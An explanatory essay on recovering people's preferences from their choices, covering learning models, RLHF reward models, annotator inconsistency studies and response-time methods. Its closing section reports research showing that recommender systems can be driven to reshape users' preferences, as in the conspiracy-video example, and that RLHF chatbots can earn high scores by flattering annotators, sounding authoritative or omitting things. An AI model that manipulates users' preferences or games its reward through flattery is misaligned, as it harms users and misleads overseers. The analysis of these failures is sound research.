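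The guarantee is weak in practice. For the two lunch places, with a true difference of 1, β = 1 and δ = 5%, it allows an error of 0.42 after 10,000 choices, nearly as large as the rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. Reducing the bound to 0.05 takes a million choices. The actual sampling error after 10,000 choices would usually be far smaller, about 0.01, but both the bound and the actual error are much larger when one option is rarely chosen.

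The observer can measure this learner's rewards only because she never stops making mistakes. Even when she knows exactly what she likes, she goes to the worse place 27% of the time, so her average regret stays at 0.27. If she erred less as she learned, the observer would soon be unable to tell how much worse the other place was. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that fixed noise isn't itself a model of exploration, and that people with limited abilities may never reach perfect estimates. When there are several states, the observer recovers the total future reward that follows each action, which determines the reward function only up to potential shaping.

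Two cases remain conjectures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that some method can predict the noisy learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows no faster than β√(nT), with an additional factor for the number of states when there is more than one. They measure this error by the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one set of probabilities is from another. A proof would also give a bound for predicting her best action. A looser bound already follows from their result about rewards, because if no estimate is off by more than e, acting on the estimates loses at most 2e in reward per round. The conjectured bounds would be better mainly because they wouldn't loosen when she rarely chooses some option.

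### When the reward function moves

These guarantees require her reward function to stay fixed. If her preference reverses halfway through the record, the counting method shows no difference between the two places, just as pooling showed none between tea and coffee.

An observer does better by copying the learner's last choice. Suppose her preferences change K times, and her regret over T rounds is at most f(T) when each choice is compared with the best one for her in that round. The observer then loses at most 1 + K + f(T), because each change can mislead him for only one extra round. But he still learns nothing about the size of the rewards.

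An observer who wants to recover a changing reward function has to assume something about how it changes, because a reward function that may change at every step can fit any behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider two such assumptions in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*.

One possibility is that the reward function changes suddenly but rarely. An algorithm for this case starts at the end of the record and works backwards for as long as a single reward function can explain the choices. When none can, it marks a change and starts again from there. This provably finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes. The algorithm was tested on a simulated agent that moved around a 5 × 5 grid for 50 steps and whose rewards changed five times. Given the agent's exact choice probabilities, it found all five changes. When it had to estimate those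 probabilities from recorded runs, it needed eight million runs to find all five reliably. It found an average of 3.5 changes with a million runs and 1.1 with 200,000, so too little data can make a changing agent look more stable than it is.

Each run repeated the same 50 steps, with the same changes at the same moments. A person goes through a particular change of taste only once, so an observer would have to pool many people and assume that they all changed in the same way at the same times. That assumption might be reasonable for hunger over a day, but hardly for a change of career.

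They also assume that a few fixed features explain the rewards at every moment, and only the weights vary. The suit buyer who starts to give style more weight than durability is an example. In one test, the agent cared about getting home and finding water, and the importance of each drifted over time. The algorithm recovered both features without knowing them in advance. When walls or sticky squares were added to the grid, the rewards the algorithm inferred predicted the agent's behaviour better than a method that assumed constant rewards, even though that method had the true features. An earlier approach assumes more about how the weights change, namely that they follow a random walk of small steps. It recovered noisier versions of the features, but it used far fewer runs because it was too slow to handle as many.

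Shehab and colleagues also assume that the agent plans for its future preferences. An agent that will want water from step 20 knows this at step 1, and may start moving towards the water early. Someone who doesn't expect her tastes to change won't prepare for the change, so the method could misread what she wanted before it.

A different approach is to keep updating an estimate, giving older evidence less weight. The simplest version estimates how often the employee goes to the noodle bar, and after each lunch moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if she went there and towards 0 if she didn't. Suppose she has gone there 73% of the time for 1,000 lunches and now switches to 27%. With a fraction of 5%, the estimate falls to about 50% after 14 lunches, while an average over all her lunches takes another 1,000. But the 5% estimate is noisy, and is typically off by about 7 percentage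 points even when her preferences are stable. A fraction of 1% reduces this error to 3 points, but the estimate then takes 69 lunches to reach 50%.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies the same idea to whole reward functions. The learners in his model improve their decisions in small steps, each in the direction that seems to raise the reward fastest. The observer sees these steps and uses them to reconstruct the reward function, with a constant step size of his own. The true function jumps at random between several possible ones, and neither side knows when. What the observer gets depends on how fast it jumps:

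- If jumps are very rare compared with his step size, he sees what looks like a constant reward function.
- If they happen at a rate that matches his step size, his estimate can follow them.
- If they are much more frequent, he gets an average of the different functions, weighted by how much of the time each one applies.

The average may describe a preference the person never has. If she prefers tea by 3 on half of all days and coffee by 1 on the rest, the average is a preference for tea by 1, which she doesn't have on any day. The observer also has to choose his step size before he knows how fast her preferences change. Krishnamurthy's learners can learn and change at the same time, but his observer needs to see the direction and size of every adjustment they make. This requirement is more realistic for a machine that tunes itself, such as the adaptive radars he has in mind, than for a person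 choosing lunch.

### If choosing creates the preference

The learning models deal with unknown preferences. Each assumes a true reward function that exists before the first choice and stays the same whatever the person tries. The methods for rewards that change over time can handle changing preferences if the form or speed of the change fits their assumptions.

Incomplete preferences fit neither group, because every model assigns a single number to each option. Suppose the employee cares about taste and health but has no view on how to weigh them against each other. The noodle bar is better by 0.3 for taste, and the canteen is better by 0.3 for health. If she always eats noodles, her regret per lunch is zero for taste and 0.3 for health, so she has no single level of regret for the theorems to limit. If she switches between the two, the counting method classifies her as nearly indifferent.

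For constructed preferences, the answer depends on how the choice creates the preference. Suppose her last lunch shapes her preference as the office worker's last drink did, so that she returns to the same place 95% of the time. Over the years, she still eats about half her lunches at each place. Counting her lunches would show no difference between the places, although she has had a strong preference every day since her first lunch. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because her estimates never settle on one reward function. The observer can still predict 95% of her lunches correctly by assuming she will return to the place where she last ate.

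Suppose instead that only her first lunch matters. She picks a place by tossing a coin, and that place is 3 units better for her from then on. Her reward function is fixed from the second lunch onwards, so the guarantee applies and the observer will eventually recover the 3 units. If he watches many new employees, he will find that half strongly prefer the noodle bar and half the canteen. He will have identified their current preferences correctly, but he would be wrong to conclude that they arrived with different tastes. He can't discover this mistake by measuring their regret, because regret compares their choices with the preferences they ended up with. It can't show whether someone who came to love the canteen would have been better off starting with noodles.

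Chan and colleagues prove that their assistant can help by occasionally ordering noodles, because her average for the noodle bar approaches a true value that doesn't depend on what the assistant orders. But if her first lunch creates the preference, the assistant decides what she will like when it orders that lunch. This power matters more when the assistant is an AI system with many users.

An assistant could also help to tell the cases apart by choosing each new employee's first lunch at random, ordering equally often from both places for several months, and then letting everyone choose for themselves. If the employees already had fixed tastes, the noodle bar should end up equally popular with those who started there and those who didn't. If the first lunch created the preference, the two groups should still differ, as people's prices for unpleasant noises did after nine trials with different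 starting numbers. Agreement between the groups would be harder to interpret, since months of eating from both places might give everyone the same new taste wherever they started.

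## Reward models trained on human comparisons

The companies that build chatbots also infer people's preferences from their choices. They ask people, whom they call annotators, to compare pairs of answers, and then use the results to train the chatbot. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and usually credit it to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. It has three steps:

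1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one.
2. The developers use many of these picks to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, while keeping it fairly close to how it wrote before.

### From picks to scores

The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and produces a number, R(x, y). *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual loss function, which measures how badly the scores fit the picks:

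loss = −average of log σ(R(x, chosen answer) − R(x, rejected answer))

Here σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which is the logistic choice rule with β = 1. A comparison contributes 0.13 to the average if the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Training changes the network in small steps that reduce the loss, which makes the annotators' picks more probable under the model.

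Suppose annotators compare answers A and B many times, and A currently scores d higher. Each pick of A pushes the difference up in proportion to 1 − σ(d), and each pick of B pushes it down in proportion to σ(d). These pushes balance when σ(d) equals A's share of the picks. If A wins 73% of the time, its score ends up 1 higher. Adding the same number to the scores of all the answers to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

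Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the picks, for example with direct preference optimisation. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this method still assumes a single reward function explains all the picks.

A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking is always complete and transitive, even if the annotators' choices were cyclic. Its coherence is therefore no evidence that the annotators had a coherent ranking. A trained model can also add instability of its own. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a model scored one date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence above another. The order reversed when the researchers added a warning to the first answer and a reassurance to the second, without changing either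 date. This fault lies in the model and could occur even if every annotator had stable preferences.

### Four assumptions

The loss function treats each pick as a noisy measurement of one fixed difference in score. This requires four assumptions:

- Each answer has a single score for the annotator, so her ranking has no gaps.
- The score is the same on every occasion, which is the stability assumption again.
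- Errors are independent. When a hundred annotators each misread a different comparison, most of their mistakes cancel out. When they all misunderstand the same instruction, their mistakes add up.
- Asking doesn't alter the answer. If the wording of the question or the order of the options creates a preference, the model learns a fact about the questionnaire.

The third assumption can fail even when everyone is careful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of annotators asked to pick the more "helpful" answer. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently, so asking them the same question twice would not expose the misunderstanding.

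### An annotator who is sometimes in a hurry

Suppose an annotator compares two answers about a dripping tap. A is a short list of steps, and B also explains why the tap drips. On 60% of occasions she is in a hurry, and A is worth 2 more to her than B. On the rest she has time to read, and B is worth 4 more. Her average utility difference is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

so B is better for her on average. But under the logistic rule she picks A 88% of the time when she is in a hurry and 2% of the time when she isn't. Overall, A's share of her picks is

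0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.54

A reward model trained on her choices therefore scores A about 0.14 higher than B. It would make the same mistake no matter how much she liked B when she had time. Even if B were worth 400 more to her at those times, she would still pick A 53% of the time.

The third step of RLHF can turn this small difference into a large one. Suppose the chatbot writes A and B equally often at first, and the developers maximise the expected score minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from that starting point. The best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.14 / 0.1), or about 4, so the chatbot writes A about 80% of the time.

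The example assumes that utilities from different occasions share a scale. The logistic rule measures utility differences relative to the size of a person's errors, so the scale stays the same only if she is equally careful each time. If she were half as careful in a hurry, the 2 would stand for a real difference of 4, and her average would favour A by 0.8. We could not tell from her picks alone which description is right.

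### Hidden context

In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data. Examples include an annotator being in a hurry, differences between annotators, and datasets that combine choices made by different criteria. The researchers prove that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many alternatives it beats.

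*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a fuller account of the same work, compares the Borda count with expected utility. Both have the form

average over contexts z of g(u(a, z))

where u(a, z) is the utility of answer a in context z. For expected utility, g leaves the number unchanged. For the Borda count, g replaces it with the share of alternatives that are worse in that context. If utilities follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, this share rises steeply in the middle and flattens at both ends, so very strong preferences count for little more than fairly strong ones. In the paper's example, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, which help poorer Americans pay for college, and preference learning gives them too little weight.

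The Borda count also makes the ranking of two answers depend on the other answers in the dataset. Suppose the developers add an answer C, which is always 1 unit worse than B for the annotator with the dripping tap, and she compares all three pairs equally often. A still beats B 54% of the time, A beats C 59% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. B now wins 60% of its comparisons and A wins 56%, so the reward model scores B about 0.1 higher than A, although her feelings about both haven't changed. An added answer slightly worse than A would have helped A instead.

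In the three-way comparison, A beats each of the others head to head but doesn't get the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the hidden-context result, adds that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wanted A to come first could claim to prefer C to B.

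The Borda count sometimes gives the right order. If the annotator preferred A by 2 in a hurry and B by 2 otherwise, the model would correctly rank A first. But we can't tell from the picks which case applies. Someone who always preferred A by 0.14 would pick it 54% of the time, as often as the annotator whose average favours B. With one pick per occasion and no record of the context, the two produce the same data, so no method can tell them apart, however many picks it has. Echenique and colleagues cite several earlier papers that reach this conclusion for anonymous groups of annotators.

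Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a remedy, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers could tell from a wide range that something unrecorded is affecting the annotators' choices, but not whether the annotators disagree with one another or each annotator's own preferences vary.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

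Ghafouri and colleagues looked for direct evidence that annotators' preferences are unstable. They used two datasets in which the same person had scored very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

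Neither figure cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, found 43,933 pairs in PRISM and an inconsistency rate of 55%. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the first count, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, and giving different scores to different answers is not inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them one prompt was in fact more harmful than the other.

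The other three PluriHarms pairs are more informative because they differ only in wording. People scored the two versions more than 15 points apart about 29% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The average scores for those two requests differed by 15 points, so the wording tended to move people in the same direction, which independent errors would not do. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only 1 point, which looks much more like ordinary noise.

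These datasets also contain ratings, but most reward models learn from comparisons. Someone who scores every answer 20 points lower on a bad day contradicts her earlier ratings but would still pick the same answer from every pair.

### Forty-four repeated items

To find out what lay behind the inconsistencies in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same model's answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted them into four groups:

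| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

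The term "non-attitude" comes from Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers, as if many had no opinion and replied anyway. Of the four cases that make preferences hard to recover, a non-attitude is closest to an incomplete preference, although someone who finds a greeting adequate may be indifferent and not know what number to give it.

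Ghafouri and colleagues chose all 44 cases because they were inconsistent. They acknowledge that the 57% is therefore a share of the contradictions, and that we can't infer from it how many annotations in general are non-attitudes. They also report that every inconsistency about generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, while most of those about subjective or value-laden content were constructed preferences. But this pattern is largely a product of their method, because they decided the category partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. They also accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

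Random picks and picks swayed by the wording of the question affect a reward model differently. Suppose 30% of the picks between two answers are made at random by people with no preference, and the rest follow a true reward difference of 2. The better answer wins 77% of the time, and the reward model infers a difference of 1.2, which is too small but puts the answers in the right order. If the wording instead pushes most annotators towards the worse answer, the model can get the order wrong, and collecting more picks with the same wording will reinforce the mistake.

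### Harm verdicts that change with the voters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects a group's verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This result depends on a different measure of inconsistency, one that doesn't use repeated questions. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of her scores. Suppose one privacy prompt asks for public information about a chief executive and another asks about children's school records. A person who scores them 5 and 60 varies more within the theme than someone who scores both 60,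 but she may simply be better at telling the prompts apart. Filtering by this measure could remove some of the most discerning annotators.

In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts would probably change whichever half was removed, so a comparison with a randomly chosen half is needed to show how many of the 17 changes were due to consistency. The simulation does show that small panels can reach different verdicts depending on who is on them, which matters to developers who collect only a few labels per item. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

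A simpler explanation for all these findings is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently. They add that the inconsistencies vary with wording and type of content, which carelessness would not obviously explain. The reply is convincing for the reactor prompts, where one wording scored higher on average. It is weaker for the greetings, because people are probably most likely to stop paying attention when the content is trivial, and someone can pass an attention check and get bored a minute later.

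Not all of the variation in PluriHarms is noise. *PluriHarms* (2026), the dataset's paper, reports that models tailored to individual annotators predicted harm scores significantly better than models of the consensus, which would be impossible if nothing in people's scores were stable. The paper also cautions that all the annotators were in the United States and scored English prompts rather than the chatbot responses that a reward model has to judge.

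### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, designed a study to measure how people's choices vary over time. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time so that people would not recognise them.

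Boerstler and colleagues had studied the same kind of decision in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), but with fewer than 50 participants. Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions within two weeks. Their results cover the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

When a comparison was repeated, people reversed their choice 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They reversed more often when the comparison was close for them, judging by their other answers, when they considered more features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the reversals aren't just random noise.

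These patterns could still come from a fixed preference. Under the logistic rule, a person whose utility difference never changes still picks the worse option 6% of the time if the difference is 2.8, and 20% of the time if it is 1.4. The rule also predicts that close comparisons will produce the most reversals, and people tend to take longer over them.

The researchers found stronger evidence of change by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They measured how often the models from two sessions agreed about the same random comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was only −0.12, but a fixed utility function with independent errors would produce no decline.

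The researchers also split people at the median on the stability of their answers and on the stability of their fitted models. For the 153 people below the median on both, models trained on one session predicted answers less accurately the further ahead those answers were. The trend was clear for three of the four sessions used for training and borderline for the other. Noise makes every answer harder to predict, but it wouldn't explain why later answers were harder to predict than earlier ones.

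Neural networks trained on each person's own answers also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these 153 people than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers. These gaps are weaker evidence of change, because noise alone would produce them. If someone gives the less usual answer to a question 20% of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences will be wrong at least that often.

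How people changed is less clear. Those whose answers were stable came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, as people did in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments on practice. The least stable group seemed to keep changing how they weighted features. But the researchers' measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, and models fitted to 60 noisy answers would differ between sessions even if the person's preferences stayed the same.

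Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI system should follow when someone's choices between patients change over time. It should probably follow the later preference if the person has thought harder about the patients, but it should follow the earlier one if the person has become tired. Either cause could produce the same sequence of choices, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

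### Asking the same question again

The most direct remedy is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. For a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person. This is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to make fine distinctions. If an annotator truly agrees with herself 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and one from 100 repeats by about 4.

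The timing of the repeats matters too. The annotator with the dripping tap would agree with herself only 50% of the time if she answered on two unrelated occasions, but 86% of the time if she answered twice in one session, while still in the same hurry or with the same time to spare. Someone with a steady preference of 0.14 for A would agree with herself about 50% of the time in both cases. Repeating questions both within and between sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did, can therefore distinguish two people whose single picks look identical.

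Asking annotators to rank three answers may help for the same reason, since a full ranking contains several comparisons made in the same state of mind. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that three-way preferences, rather than choices between two answers, are necessary when differences between annotators go unrecorded.

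Repeating an item can't detect a preference that its wording produces every time, so Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend writing some items in two equivalent versions and giving each version to different annotators. This shows how far the wording moves the average, though someone has to judge whether the versions are equivalent.

### Giving some picks more weight than others

When preferences change permanently, developers can give recent choices more weight. Keswani and colleagues cite one such method, by Son and colleagues. The extra weight makes the scores reflect the change sooner but also makes them noisier, as with the running estimate of how often the employee ate noodles.

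Giving recent choices more weight would not help much with the annotator who is sometimes in a hurry. Her preferences shift back and forth, so the result would depend on how often she had been in a hurry lately. If participants in the kidney study simplified their decisions because they were tired, recency weighting would give the most influence to the answers they gave when most tired.

Noise-robust training makes the opposite assumption, that the preference stays the same and some of the labels are wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues developed a method for training language models on noisy feedback in 2024. In a simple version of the idea, every label has the same chance ε of being the opposite of what the annotator meant. If A wins a share q of the recorded picks, its share without these errors would be

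(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q = 54% and ε = 10%, this gives 55%, so the correction makes the reward model slightly more confident that A is better. If ε is below 50%, the correction can't move a share from one side of 50% to the other, so it can't fix a ranking that a change of mood has reversed.

More flexible models could give each annotator and each item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such models exist but argue that they still blur the important distinction between non-attitudes, which contain no information about what someone values, and constructed preferences, which may contain some if the wording stays the same. Keswani and colleagues similarly conclude that developers need to know why people's answers change over time before they can choose a correction.

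### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options, A and B. The evidence starts at zero and changes at an average rate v. The person picks A if it reaches the threshold b first and B if it reaches −b first. In Echenique and colleagues' version, v is A's utility minus B's. If we ignore how long each decision takes, the model reduces to the logistic choice rule, with β = 2b.

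With b = 1/2, the annotator with the dripping tap takes an average of 0.19 units of time to decide when she is in a hurry and prefers A by 2, but only 0.12 units when she prefers B by 4. Her response times therefore contain the information about how strong her preference is that her picks leave out.

Extracting it takes some care. For a person with a single fixed preference,

v = b × (share of picks for A − share for B) / (average response time)

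But pooling all the annotator's occasions in this formula still wrongly favours A, by about 0.2. Echenique and colleagues instead give each pick a weight that depends on how long it took. Very quick picks get a large weight and very slow ones almost none. They prove that only one smooth weighting function makes the expected weighted pick equal to v for every value of v. Averaging the weighted picks then gives the average utility difference, which for this annotator is −0.4, in favour of B. The method works even if each anonymous person makes only one choice, and b can be estimated from the response times.

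Inferring the strength of a preference from response time relies on everyone having the same threshold b on every occasion. Someone in a hurry probably decides on less evidence, which would lower b and could make the method overestimate their preference for A. The recorded time also includes the time a person takes to perceive the question, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes, and an annotator may spend a minute reading two long answers and a few seconds deciding between them. Both that paper and Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for this, but reading times vary much more for chatbots' answers than for the simple options in most laboratory tests.

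Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on an experiment about choices over time. The method did as well as a version that knew b in advance, while the error of the method that used only choices stayed constant however much data it had. Standard datasets for training chatbots don't yet record response times, so nobody knows how well the method would work on them.

### How much picks alone can support

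In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study a transformer that is given some of a new person's choices and has to predict her others without further training. According to their introduction, this is "fundamentally impossible" from choices alone if her preferences are unlike those in the training data, even with expressive transformers and unlimited data.

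Their proof covers only a transformer with a single layer and a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of their input. This network averages the features of the options the person picked and rejected, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. But under the logistic rule, the relationship between her preferences and that average is curved, so no fixed matrix can recover everyone's preferences from the average. The theorem shows that for some populations the predictions stay wrong even with infinitely many examples.

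The limit comes from the network rather than the picks. If one person has a fixed utility function and chooses by the logistic rule, ordinary logistic regression can recover that function from enough varied picks, because the frequency of each pick reflects the strength of the preference. But picks can't reveal the average preference of a mixed group, or of a person who varies between occasions, when nobody records who chose or in what circumstances.

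Sun and colleagues' experiments still suggest that response times are useful. In simulations, GPT-2 predicted 93% of picks correctly for people like those in its training data but only 69% for people with different preferences. With response times, the figures were 91% and 88%. Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of options, each of which gave one of two foods at random. After 16 examples from people not seen in training, accuracy was 63% without response times and 71% with them. The method averages the picks and times of several people it assumes have the same preferences, so developers would first have to know which people do.

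Neither use of response times would show whether a preference existed before the question. Echenique and colleagues explain that the drift-diffusion model can represent someone who is learning from a stream of noisy impressions which of two options is better. On this reading, v is fixed before she starts to think, and she spends a few seconds discovering it. But an annotator who would have passed over a milder wording might very quickly judge a request harmful because the phrase "ignoring alarms" makes it seem dangerous. The method would then record a strong preference, and the timing would not show that the wording had produced it.

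## When the AI system changes the preferences it learns

A chatbot or recommender system that learns from its users' reactions can help to produce the preferences it is learning. If a reply or video makes people easier to please later, training can favour it, even if the developers never intended to change anyone. A badly worded question can also push an annotator towards one answer, but the question doesn't adapt to her as these systems adapt to their users.

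### A reward function that can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this situation with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds the person's evaluative state, written θ, to the usual states and actions. This includes anything that affects how she judges what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. When the system takes action a in state s, one rule gives the probability of the next state and the next evaluative state together:

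T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action can therefore change the world, the person's way of judging it, or both.

The model suits changing preferences best, since it assumes that the person has a definite reward function R_θ at every moment. It can therefore represent a preference that the system's own question constructs only as a replacement for an earlier reward function. It doesn't distinguish unknown preferences from changing ones. For example, when someone discovers that she likes coffee, her beliefs change, so her θ changes even if her taste doesn't. Like the earlier reward models, it can't represent incomplete preferences.

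A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it achieves the highest expected total of R_θ over all steps, including those at which the person no longer has θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every evaluative state the person could reach. If one policy were optimal with respect to all of them, the system could follow it without anyone deciding which state's evaluation to use.

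### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. Showing him a video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values each video at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he values it at 100. If he values doing nothing at 0 in both states, the best policy is never to show the videos according to his natural preferences, and always to show them according to his preferences as a conspiracy theorist. The situation is therefore normatively ambiguous.

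Recommender systems usually learn from clicks or other signs of engagement, which reflect what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that such systems in effect score each step by the person's current evaluation. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system shows him a video at every one of H steps. He judges the first video by his natural evaluation and the rest as a conspiracy theorist, so the total is

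−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist yields −100 over one step, 0 over two steps (the same as doing nothing), 100 over three and 800 over ten. It is therefore the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps, because Bob's later approval outweighs his first objection.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial evaluation would prevent this. Each video would count as −100, however much he came to enjoy it. Developers do something similar when they train a reward model once and then optimise a system against it. But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when they collect his data. Every video now counts as 100, so the system keeps showing them to him. If the system had left him alone, he would have given up the theories after one step.

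Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It continues even if Bob changes his mind. Suppose he returns to his natural state with two steps left. The system converts him again, because two more videos would total 200 under his initial evaluation. Under his current evaluations they would total 0, so the system would gain nothing from converting him. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

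Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, and rates each step at −10. An assistant that maximises his initial evaluation encourages him to become a poet and to stay one.

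### Planning over shorter and longer horizons

Bob's case may suggest that a system should plan only one step ahead. A short horizon rules out some kinds of influence, because a system that learns from single conversations can't discover a way of changing someone that takes twenty conversations. It can also remove the incentive to influence someone, as it does in Bob's case.

Planning over a longer horizon can give a recommender system less reason to show clickbait. Suppose a sensational article is worth 3 to a reader today and an ordinary one is worth 2, but after any clickbait she trusts the site less and values every article at 1. Clickbait gives the higher total over one step, but over three steps it gives 5 (3 + 1 + 1), while ordinary articles give 6. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

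They also prove that long horizons create an incentive for influence in a broad class of cases. Suppose a person has two possible evaluative states, and the system can move her from the first to the second but never back. Suppose also that her average score per step can be higher after the change than the best average without it. A system that scores each step by her evaluations at the time and maximizes the total will then make the change if the horizon is long enough. For example, a change that lowers the total by 1,000 once but raises the average from 5 to 6 makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. The result holds even if her earlier self would have found the change appalling.

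### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table shows what a system optimizing each one would do with Bob over ten steps if he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His own at each step | Shows the videos | Favours changes that raise later scores |
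| Final reward | His own at the end | Shows the videos | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | His own at the start | Nothing | Can lock in views he would have outgrown |
| Myopic reward | His own now, with no planning ahead | Nothing | Still favours clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had at each step without the system | Nothing | Can't improve on how he would have developed alone |
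| Constrained real-time reward | His own at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how his evaluations develop | Nothing | Forbids good influence too |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Someone has to justify the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every one he could reach | Nothing | Often permits nothing else |

The first four rows use evaluations that Bob actually has at some point. Final reward is appealing because people often judge a decision better in hindsight, but it favours influencing Bob even over a single step. One video scores 100 because Bob judges it after it has made him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, since annotators rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. Myopic reward protects Bob only while he is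 in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the next video is worth 100 to him and the system shows it.

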